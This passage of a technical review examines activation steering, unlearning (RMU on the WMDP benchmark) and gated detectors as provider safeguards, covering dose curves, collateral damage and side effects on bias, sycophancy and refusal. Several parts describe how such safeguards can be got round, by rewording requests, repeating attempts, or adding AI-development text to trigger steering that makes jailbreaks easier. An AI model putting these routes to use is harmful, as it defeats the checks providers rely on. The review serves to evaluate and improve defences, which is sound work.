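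They then improved the vectors by subtracting the activation for the same final question and opening words without the instruction or examples that called for the behavior. Compared with the usual subtraction of contrasting examples, this raised success with averaged vectors from 60 to 86 percent in Gemma, 35 to 55 percent in Llama and 58 to 73 percent in Qwen. These figures come from the best layers and strengths found in a search, so a provider that fixed its settings in advance might do worse. The gains still show that some older failures came from badly made vectors. Engineering skill was not among the targets, so whether a better vector can suppress it remains untested here.

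### The dose curve

Even a good vector needs a suitable strength, α. If α is too low, the model keeps most of the target capability, and if α is too high, the text becomes repetitive, irrelevant or meaningless. A safeguard meant to make the model give plausible but weaker answers needs an α between these extremes, and the usable range may be narrow or may not exist.

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviors, the target trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over their trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompting scored about 80 and about 88. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions, while in earlier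 layers the target concept first became more prominent and then less so.

A fall in unwanted behavior can be misleading without a measure of text quality. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 3 8B away from unsafe answers in three categories. The share of unsafe answers fell from between 80 and 92.5 percent to zero, but coherence scores fell by 33 to 41 percent, and helpfulness fell in two of the three categories. Some answers may have become safe partly because they no longer made much sense.

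Raj measured the gap between an effective steering strength and a damaging one. The 56 cases covered seven behaviors in four models, each steered toward more of the behavior and toward less. For each case, Raj picked the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on the three general tests within a set limit, then checked it on new questions.

| Allowed loss on general tests | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
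|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

With the tightest limit, 1 point, the best choice in most cases was not to steer. This is partly because Raj required strong statistical evidence that the loss was small, which is hard to get with such a tight limit. The behavioral effect nearly always held on new questions, and the settings failed mainly because they damaged general ability more than expected.

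To compare steering strength across models, Raj divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. The models got worse at predicting ordinary text as this ratio increased, with a correlation of 0.82. This damage depended largely on the vector's size, while the target behavior depended on its direction.

To evaluate steering as a safeguard, a provider would need to plot accuracy on restricted tasks, accuracy on related legitimate tasks and text quality against the steering strength α. If all three fall together, no strength will suppress the restricted capability without also reducing legitimate accuracy and text quality.

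### What an average can hide

A vector with a good average effect may do nothing on some requests and help on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed this in two open models with multiple-choice questions on 40 topics, mostly opinions and personality. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer changed as they varied the steering strength. On several topics, steering moved the preference away from the target answer for almost half of the questions.

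Some of the variation came from details that should not matter. Models could be easier to steer when the target answer was labeled "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when building the vectors. In a technical safeguard, the effect might similarly depend on the programming language or on how the customer lays out the question.

In a hypothetical example of how this can affect a safeguard, ten restricted requests each have an 80 percent chance of getting a useful answer, and steering lowers the average to 60 percent in two ways.

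| Requests | Before steering | After: even effect | After: uneven effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 60% |

With the uneven effect, five requests get the model's usual help and two get better help than they would without steering. A person who rewords a request a few times may find a version that steering barely affects. Someone flagged by mistake may lose the model's help entirely.

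The reliability of steering is partly predictable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 of these multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. Both are signs that one direction describes the behavior well. However, Bas and Novak found almost no relation between the size of the difference and the success of steering across their 50 behaviors. The results are compatible if success depends on how consistent the difference is, since two sets of activations can overlap a lot even when the average gap between them is large.

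Multiple-choice results may also fail to carry over to free-text answers. Raj had a judge model score free-text answers from 0 to 4. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering either toward or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A provider therefore has to test the safeguard on complete answers like those its customers receive.

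Repeated attempts weaken the safeguard further, even where steering works as intended. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If steering lowers p from 80 to 30 percent, someone who tries eight times still has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one good answer. They also have to recognize which answer is good. This is easy when bad code crashes, but much harder when it runs and trains a slightly worse model.

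## What unlearning and switchable adapters show about precision

Unlearning experiments measure precision more fully than most steering experiments because researchers test both the knowledge a model should lose and the knowledge it should keep. Some unlearning methods act only on matching requests, as conditional steering does, and their results show how much of the precision comes from the trigger that selects those requests.

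### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). The 2024 paper also introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Specialists asked about knowledge that leads up to a weapon or is closely related to one, to keep the questions from being dangerous.

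RMU trains the model on two kinds of text. The hazardous text consists of biology papers and hacking material from GitHub. A forget loss pulls every activation on this text, at one chosen layer, toward the same point c·u. Here u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets how far out the point lies. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia, and a retain loss holds each activation h on it close to its original value h₀:

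forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and λ sets how much the ordinary text counts. Suppose activations have three numbers, u is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target point is (6, 0, 8). An activation of (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) on hazardous text has a squared distance of 73.4 from that point, and training changes the model's weights to reduce that distance. If training succeeds, all hazardous text produces nearly the same very long activation, which the later layers cannot use.

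Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after RMU; guessing would score 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, including the four in the last rows.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
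| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Accuracy on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while the MMLU average fell by at most 2 points. But two of the models did no better than chance in introductory virology, and accuracy in computer security fell by 20 to 38 points. These losses barely affect the MMLU average because it covers 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, Zephyr's loss of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

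The damage was much smaller in subjects a little further from the target. Scores fell by 5 points or less in college biology and by about 3 points at most in hazardous chemistry, which the researchers chose not to unlearn.

The choice of ordinary text helps explain why the model got worse at virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing text, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, because training on similar text restored some of the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss therefore preserved the model's handling of encyclopedia articles, with nothing in the training specifically protecting introductory virology.

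People can often recover knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, so a score near chance does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

An earlier version of RMU used a steering vector to push activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice, much like the clumsy-minus-competent vector in the earlier engineering example. Li and colleagues then found that the method worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random vector of the same length worked just as well. This supports the idea that a provider can disrupt a capability without finding a direction tied to it. But RMU overwrites nearly everything in the activation, whereas a steering vector changes only the component along its own direction at that layer. A random steering vector might therefore do much less damage.

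The direction can still affect other behavior. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), researchers replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous knowledge and also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Newer methods are designed to change less of the activation. *Forget What Comes Next* removes only the information that helps predict the next token. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) keeps RMU's basic approach but moves activations mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the hazardous text.

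### Damage to neighboring subjects

Later studies found the same pattern with other unlearning methods. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts test material into three bands by its distance from the forgotten material and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting each. In every combination of model and method, predictions worsened most in the nearest band and least in the farthest, though for many individual items they worsened far more than the band's average. The harm also depended on which material was forgotten. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the most damaging of 100 sets of material did 2.15 times as much harm as the least damaging.

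Distance here can mean distance between activations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the model's answers changed most on retained items whose activations were closest to those of the forgotten items. *GONE* (2026) found that the probability of correct answers differed by 10 percent between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar, even though its method includes a term to preserve similar facts.

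Multiple-choice tests may miss part of the damage, because a model can pick the right option out of four and still be unable to explain the subject. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a language model to write open-ended questions from keywords in the forgotten material. The questions cover harmless topics that share words or concepts with that material, and the researchers compare the answers a model gives before and after unlearning.

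Some of the damage from unlearning is avoidable. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained without the unwanted images. Several unlearning methods caused errors on similar images that the retrained classifiers still recognized, so removing the unwanted images from training doesn't by itself explain those errors.

In other cases, a model cannot forget enough of one set while keeping enough of the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition that a developer can use to predict when no single training step can do both. In the extreme case, the two sets are identical, as with the student and the engineer who send the same question.

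Between these extremes, the damage depends on how closely the model ties the two kinds of knowledge together. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models with different degrees of this entanglement after the same amount of forgetting. With one method, the most entangled model lost about four times as much neighboring knowledge as the least entangled ones. RMU caused by far the smallest losses of the three methods tested, too small to show whether entanglement made them worse.

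### Adding a separate detector

Even ordinary unlearning seems to create something like a trigger inside the model. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai et al., 2025) examined models that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. After unlearning, activations for questions about the forgotten authors moved to a region of their own. If unlearning had erased the facts, those activations should have resembled the ones for authors the models had never encountered. The models still recognized the forgotten material and suppressed their answers to it.

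Other methods make this recognition step explicit and leave the original weights unchanged. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a separate classifier to detect prompts about the forbidden subject. They then add noise to those prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Changing only the first number in each embedding was enough. The researchers tuned the strength of the noise on 100 synthetic questions with one small model, then used the same setting on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

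In Zephyr 7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.2 to 24.7 percent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.9 percent. In DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the largest model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 76.5 to 23.2 percent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 74.7 percent.

Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test on Zephyr, in which the model had to forget three subjects but retain a closely related subject for each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

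| Subject | Original | RMU | Noise on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: economics | 58.1 | 27.3 | 20.6 |
| Keep: econometrics | 47.4 | 41.2 | 47.4 |
| Forget: law | 45.0 | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| Keep: jurisprudence | 74.1 | 37.0 | 74.1 |
| Forget: physics | 41.8 | 27.0 | 23.1 |
| Keep: mathematics | 34.6 | 29.2 | 34.6 |

RMU halved accuracy in jurisprudence, while the gated method left accuracy in all three neighboring subjects unchanged. As with the sparse-autoencoder method, the unchanged scores are evidence that the classifier flags the right questions, but not that the alteration itself is precise. Noise that reduces accuracy on law questions to chance would probably do the same to jurisprudence questions flagged by mistake.

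The model could still write under the noise. In a test on BBC News articles that a model had memorized, its output under the noise no longer resembled the originals, but 50 percent of its tokens were still distinct, compared with 61 percent without the noise. Some methods that retrain the weights produced almost entirely repetitive text, with under 2 percent distinct tokens. However, fluent text may still be wrong, and a customer would find that harder to notice than repetition.

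*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) switches on an adapter instead of adding noise. The detector is a separate small language model trained only on the material to forget. It compares each input with that material and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies the adapter's effect, as the gate in *CLEAR* does. The adapter is trained to produce random labels or "I don't know" answers. The whole system added 5.6 percent to the compute for each answer.

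The researchers also tested a single adapter on requests to forget that arrived one after another. One task used questions about invented authors, with real authors and world facts as distant tests. In the other, the model classified what users of a virtual assistant wanted, with two tasks about the meaning of sentence pairs as distant tests. Accuracy is in percent.

| Task and stage | Forgotten | Nearest retained | Distant test 1 | Distant test 2 |
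|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, third request | 90.0 → 19.7 | 85.8 → 84.9 | 89.0 → 88.8 | 86.3 → 86.1 |
| Assistant, first request | 99.9 → 14.3 | 99.8 → 98.9 | 88.0 → 84.8 | 88.7 → 87.5 |
| Assistant, second request | 99.9 → 55.6 | 99.8 → 94.1 | 88.0 → 87.0 | 88.7 → 89.3 |
| Assistant, third request | 99.9 → 42.4 | 99.8 → 97.8 | 88.0 → 86.6 | 88.7 → 89.0 |

In three of the four rows, scores fell more on the material nearest the target than on either distant test. The largest drop on the nearest material, 5.7 points, came at the stage where the adapter was also worst at suppressing its target. In the assistant task, the adapter suppressed its target much less well once it had to cover more than one subject. This could be a problem for a provider that wants one adapter to restrict several capabilities.

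### Gates that use the model's own activations

Ren and colleagues built a gate into the model. At three of its later layers, a small function takes the activation of the last token in the request and gives a value g(h) between 0 and 1. That value multiplies a learned change φ(h) to the same activation:

h' = h + g(h)·φ(h)

Conditional steering has the same form, but it uses a fixed vector α·v instead of φ(h) and usually changes every token of the answer. The addition is less than 0.05 percent of the model's size.

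On the WMDP questions, the gate helped less than in the experiments with separate detectors. Ren and colleagues combined it with RMU's training objective and adjusted the strength so that MMLU accuracy would be about the same with and without the gate. In Llama 3.1, ordinary RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 69.6 percent to 49.4 and MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points. With the gate, biology accuracy fell to 37.2 percent and MMLU accuracy fell by 3.4 points. In Mistral 7B, the gated version reduced WMDP accuracy slightly less than ordinary RMU did, and MMLU accuracy still fell by 4.6 points.

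Virology and computer security alone cannot account for that loss. Even if each subject lost 40 points, the average over 57 subjects would fall by only about 1.4 points. The gate must have affected questions in other subjects too, either by opening fully on some of them or by staying slightly open on many.

A gate also seems to protect best the kinds of questions it was trained not to flag. One experiment with Mistral on invented authors scored how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's output. The score fell from 0.994 to 0.956 for the remaining invented authors and further, from 0.622 to 0.539, for world facts, which are less closely related to the unlearned material. The larger drop is probably because the gate's training examples of acceptable questions came from the remaining invented authors and included no world facts.

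The sparse-autoencoder method of Muhamed and colleagues also uses the model's own activations as its trigger. It flags a text when the share of tokens that activate the forbidden features exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text. The method therefore flags about 5 percent of that harmless text, a hundred times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's two-stage trigger flagged.

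The gate did improve suppression. The model scored 29.6 percent on the biology questions with this method, 50 percent with RMU, and 59.2 percent with an older method that suppressed the same kind of features token by token, without first classifying the whole request.

But the test of what the model kept was easy. For the biology experiment, it used 305 questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, and none on virology. For the cybersecurity experiment, the researchers replaced computer science, the nearest subject, with biology. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tests a similar method of unlearning hazardous biology on the same four distant subjects. RMU also scored 99.5 percent on the questions Muhamed and colleagues used, although it had ruined performance on virology in the larger models Li and colleagues used,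 so a high score on this test cannot show whether a new method spares neighboring subjects. The gated method's scores work out to two errors in 305 questions, both in human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology.

### Where the remaining damage falls

A gate reduces the average damage to a subject in proportion to how rarely it flags that subject. Let f be the share of a subject's questions that the trigger flags, A the model's normal accuracy on them and B its accuracy when altered. If flagged questions are otherwise typical, then:

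average loss = f · (A − B)

In a distant subject such as geography, the trigger flags almost no questions, so the average loss is close to zero however crude the alteration. It flags a much larger share in subjects close to the target. At launch, for example, the biology trigger for Claude Fable 5 flagged 11 of 15 virology questions in the test by seconds0, and none in mathematics. Suppose a provider combined a trigger like that with an alteration that damaged virology as badly as RMU did in Zephyr. Average accuracy in virology would fall from 52.4 to about 33 percent, and accuracy in mathematics would not change.

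The average is also a poor guide to how much any one person is affected. Overall accuracy could fall by half a point because the trigger flagged 2 percent of questions and accuracy on those fell by 25 points, or because it flagged half of all questions and accuracy on those fell by only 1 point. In the first case most users notice nothing, but if the model normally scores 50 percent, the few flagged by mistake get answers no better than guesses.

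The methods in these experiments were designed to reduce accuracy to chance. A safeguard on AI development might weaken engineering skill only partly, so B could be much higher. The trigger would still have to distinguish the targeted requests from similar ones, such as those about university machine learning courses or scientific software that runs on many chips. None of these experiments measured how much a gated method would damage such work.

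Damage can also spread within a single request. Ren and colleagues tested models that had unlearned some invented authors through conventional retraining. They combined ordinary questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, with forbidden ones, such as who wrote a particular invented book. The models answered the ordinary questions well when asked alone. When a forbidden question followed, the activations moved toward the region for forgotten material, and the ordinary answers got worse. Similarly, if a customer asks about a spreadsheet and a training run in one message, a trigger that flags the whole request could worsen the answer about the spreadsheet.

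## Which unrelated behaviors shift in flagged answers

Steering can also change behavior that has little to do with a model's technical ability. When the trigger flags a request for training code, the answer may be technically worse, as the provider intended, but also more cautious, wordier or more likely to agree with the customer.

### Kinds of specificity

An intervention can be specific in some respects but not others. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means behavior closely related to the target is preserved. Robust specificity means that behavior is preserved even under pressure, for example when a user adds a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training). Of the 12 earlier steering works they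 compare, eight measured fluency or general performance, two checked a closely related behavior, and none checked that behavior under attack.

Fluency and general knowledge need separate tests. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text high probability, but a fluent answer can still be wrong or irrelevant. Bas and Novak found that steered models often failed to address the user's question and produced the steered behavior instead.

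A provider that restricts help with AI development would therefore need to test at least whether its flagged answers read well, get general exam questions right, handle ordinary programming, and still refuse dangerous requests. Programming needs its own test because unlearning often damages harmless skills close to the removed topic, as with the losses in virology. Refusals matter because a flagged request still goes to a strong model, and the provider relies on that model to refuse dangerous requests.

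### How one vector moves many behaviors

At the layer where the provider adds it, a steering vector leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. But the directions for other traits are rarely exactly perpendicular to it. Let u be the direction for some other trait, and suppose that u and v both have length 1. Then u·v is their cosine similarity, and:

shift along u = α · (u·v)

Suppose the steering vector v makes engineering answers clumsier and the direction u tracks caution. With a strength of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, every steered activation moves 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 toward caution. Whether that is a large shift depends on how much activations normally vary along u. If their standard deviation across ordinary prompts is 0.5, the shift is 1.6 / 0.5 = 3.2 standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 1 in 1,500 ordinary prompts would be that far above average without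 steering.

A cosine of 0.2 is much larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. In the example, a random vector would shift caution by only about 0.13, a quarter of a standard deviation. A vector built from text can overlap much more with caution if the clumsy examples were also more hesitant.

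This calculation covers only one layer. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses a similar approximation for features at later layers, replacing u with the feature's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the feature fastest. The approximation works only for small changes. The gradient also depends on the text, so the same vector can affect caution strongly on one prompt and weakly on another. Even a large shift along u may not make the answer more cautious, because a direction that detects a trait does not always control it.

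The calculation also implies that side effects are symmetric. Since u·v equals v·u, steering toward clumsiness should affect caution exactly as much as steering toward caution affects clumsiness.

### Side effects across 67 behaviors

Side effects are often asymmetric. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviors, ranging from concision to detecting harmful intent, and built a steering vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. About 50 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The researchers applied each of these at five strengths to 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry customer messages and borderline-harmful requests, which produced about 128,000 answers per model. A separate judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4, and the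 researchers measured how each score changed as the strength increased.

Side effects were common even though the study used only steering strengths that kept the text fluent, with perplexity at most 20 percent higher than normal. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest was in Gemma 3 4B, where steering toward clearer explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points and steering toward more secure code raised it by 0.92.

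Random vectors had almost no effect, as in Raj's experiments. In a small control test, they changed scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or terser, and this pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. Vectors that made a model explain more and take more initiative also made it less concise, and other vectors did the reverse. Answer length alone explained at most 19 percent of the effects. If a vector for suppressing engineering skill behaves similarly, customers may notice a change in how much the model explains before they notice a fault in the code.

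The asymmetry was sometimes so strong that two behaviors had opposite effects on each other. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't correctly predict both effects in these pairs. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 percent of the variation for behaviors left out of the fitting.

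A steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector also poorly predicted its effect on refusal, so a provider cannot assume a vector is safe just because it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal vector.

These scores come mainly from one judge model. Scores from a second model, made by another company, correlated closely with the judge's on the answers it rescored (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors, the ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four. The widespread changes are probably real, but a customer may not notice a score change of 0.2.

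### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects using only unsteered answers. They trained a linear probe, r, to recognize each behavior from activations a few layers after the point of steering. They then fitted a matrix, W, that predicts those later activations from the ones at the steering layer. Together these give a forecast:

predicted effect = (W·v)·r

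Suppose activations have two numbers, the steering vector v is (1, 0), and the vector r that detects the other behavior is (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero, which predicts no effect. But if W, which represents the intervening layers, turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.5), the forecast is 0.5, because those layers move part of the change into r's direction. Swapping the two behaviors can also change the forecast, since v describes how the change enters the model and r describes how a behavior appears later.

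For the 10 percent of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change (increase or decrease) right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The test covered only behaviors that the probes could detect reliably.

Effect size depended more on which behavior the researchers measured than on which one they steered. The measured behavior alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation, and the steered behavior alone explained 5 to 15 percent. Some behaviors therefore change easily under many vectors. A provider that has measured several vectors can use the results to forecast the effects of a new one and decide which behaviors to check. The forecasts are too rough to replace those checks, as their average rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39.

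Forecasts also help when steering with individual features from sparse autoencoders. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B, and measured whether each feature had a consistent effect across texts and how many other features it disturbed. Simple statistics collected beforehand, such as how close other features' directions are to a feature's own, partly predicted both.

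The benefit of selecting the features with the best forecasts varied by model. On new text, these features were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features in GPT-2 small. They were reliably better only on consistency in Pythia and only on disturbance in Llama, while Gemma showed a partial benefit. The most useful statistic also varied, so a provider would have to repeat the analysis for each new model. Duan measured changes inside the model and in its next-token scores, and these changes may be hard to translate into differences in a full answer.

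### Bias, flattery and political views

Most of these experiments used small open models, but Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested a commercial one, Claude 3 Sonnet. The company steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. For all 29, strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy, while stronger steering reduced it sharply.

Side effects appeared even within that range. Raising a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic's labels for the features, based on the texts in which they were active, did not reliably predict the effects of steering. Features for neutrality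 and for multiple perspectives had a welcome broad effect, lowering bias scores in all nine categories tested.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, examined such effects more broadly, with five steering methods, 18 datasets and three main models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered models to refuse less, to make up fewer facts or to show less social bias, then tested everything else. They measured the unintended change with a score called entanglement:

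entanglement = √(average of (steered score − normal score)²)

If four unrelated tests change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is about 7.1 points (√50) because squaring the changes keeps opposite ones from canceling out.

Social behavior was the most vulnerable, with scores worsening by up to 76 percent. It included sycophancy, preference for particular brands, claims to human-like traits and attempts to prolong a conversation. Steering against refusal lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26 percent. Steering against made-up facts shifted political answers by as much as 25 percent toward the right or 28 percent toward the left, depending on the model.

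Accuracy on reasoning questions changed by less than 2 percent on average, perhaps partly because the standard setup rejected any steering strength that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Removing that filter often more than doubled entanglement. A provider that wants to weaken engineering skill may need strengths the filter would have rejected, so the small change in accuracy is weak evidence that a safeguard would preserve reasoning.

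A good overall score can also hide what steering does. Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended in models without fine-tuning, but it mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models.

### Effects on refusal

Steering for a harmless trait can make a model refuse too little or too much. Experiments that target refusal directly show how far steering can shift it in either direction.

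In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make the small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more often. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active during a refusal and held it at a fixed high value. The table gives percentages, and its refusal rates come from a test set that includes disguised harmful requests.

| Measure | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
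|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model's accuracy fell because it gave more wrong answers; the researchers found no case of it refusing an exam question. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than the others. Its accuracy fell in all five broad MMLU categories, including in harmless subjects such as mathematics. Passing activations through the autoencoder without steering lowered MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points, so most of the drop came from the steering.

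Steering a feature for Western philosophy sometimes lowered accuracy even more than steering the refusal feature did, so the damage was not specific to refusal. In one answer, the model said that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The results still depended heavily on the choice of feature. When O'Brien and colleagues held a second refusal feature at 12, the model refused 79.1 percent of unsafe prompts and 19.5 percent of safe ones, and its mathematics accuracy was 76.9 percent. This feature was less effective than the first but did much less harm. A provider choosing between steering vectors would therefore need to compare their side effects at a similar level of suppression.

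Goyal and Daumé steered in the opposite direction, to reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They tested five methods in four models. For most of the vectors, they included refusals of harmful requests in the examples to preserve proper refusals. The table shows results for the simplest method, which subtracts average activations. Figures are percentages before and after steering. A separate classifier scored safety, and a higher score means less harmful answers.

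| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on harmful prompts | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

None of the changes in MMLU accuracy in this table was statistically significant. Safety fell by at most 8 points on plainly worded harmful prompts, but by 15 to 28 points with jailbreaks. The jailbreak test combined 25 known jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. All five methods reduced safety under jailbreaks in all four models.

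The researchers examined the activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak were much closer to harmless requests, so a vector that pushed the model to answer harmless requests also pushed it to answer disguised harmful ones. Better examples of plain refusals might not fix this, because the disguised requests lie in a different region of activation space.

A provider trying to weaken engineering skill would use a different vector, which could weaken refusal less or even strengthen it. But if the vector did weaken refusal, someone could deliberately add text about AI development to trigger the safeguard and make the model easier to jailbreak. The provider would have to test refusals with the safeguard on, including under attack, even if the same model passed every safety test with it off.

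### What a trigger changes

All the results so far come from steering that is always on. Steering only flagged requests changes who is exposed to the side effects, but those requests still get the same vector at the same strength.

Some designs use the trigger to choose the steering direction instead of switching steering on and off. *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao, uses the model's activations to classify each request, then steers toward refusal if it classifies the request as harmful and away from refusal if it classifies it as harmless. Across four older models, false refusals on one test of safe prompts that sound dangerous fell by 24.7 points on average. Refusals of the unsafe prompts in the same test also fell, by 1 to 6.5 points. When the classifier misses a harmful request, this design steers the model toward answering it, whereas an on-off trigger would apply no steering.

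Siu and colleagues tested a gate that switches steering on or off using the condition vectors of CAST. For steering against refusal, the gate kept the effectiveness of unfiltered steering and reduced entanglement to near the level of the filtered setup. It worked less well for steering against bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so it fired too often. Some serious side effects remained even with the gate. Steering Llama 3.1 8B against one kind of made-up answer still made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, far more biased, and worse on moral questions.

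A gate can lower average entanglement by steering fewer unrelated prompts, even if each steered answer changes as much as it would without the gate. The same caveat applies to accuracy in the unlearning experiments.

Experiments that steer every request can be a better guide to the side effects a customer with a flagged request will see than the average across all of a gated system's traffic, provided they test similar requests. Flagged requests contain much more code and technical language than most chatbot traffic, so someone asking for help with a university training run may see different side effects from those measured on moral questions or angry customer messages.

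## Effects on reasoning, long tasks and the model's conduct

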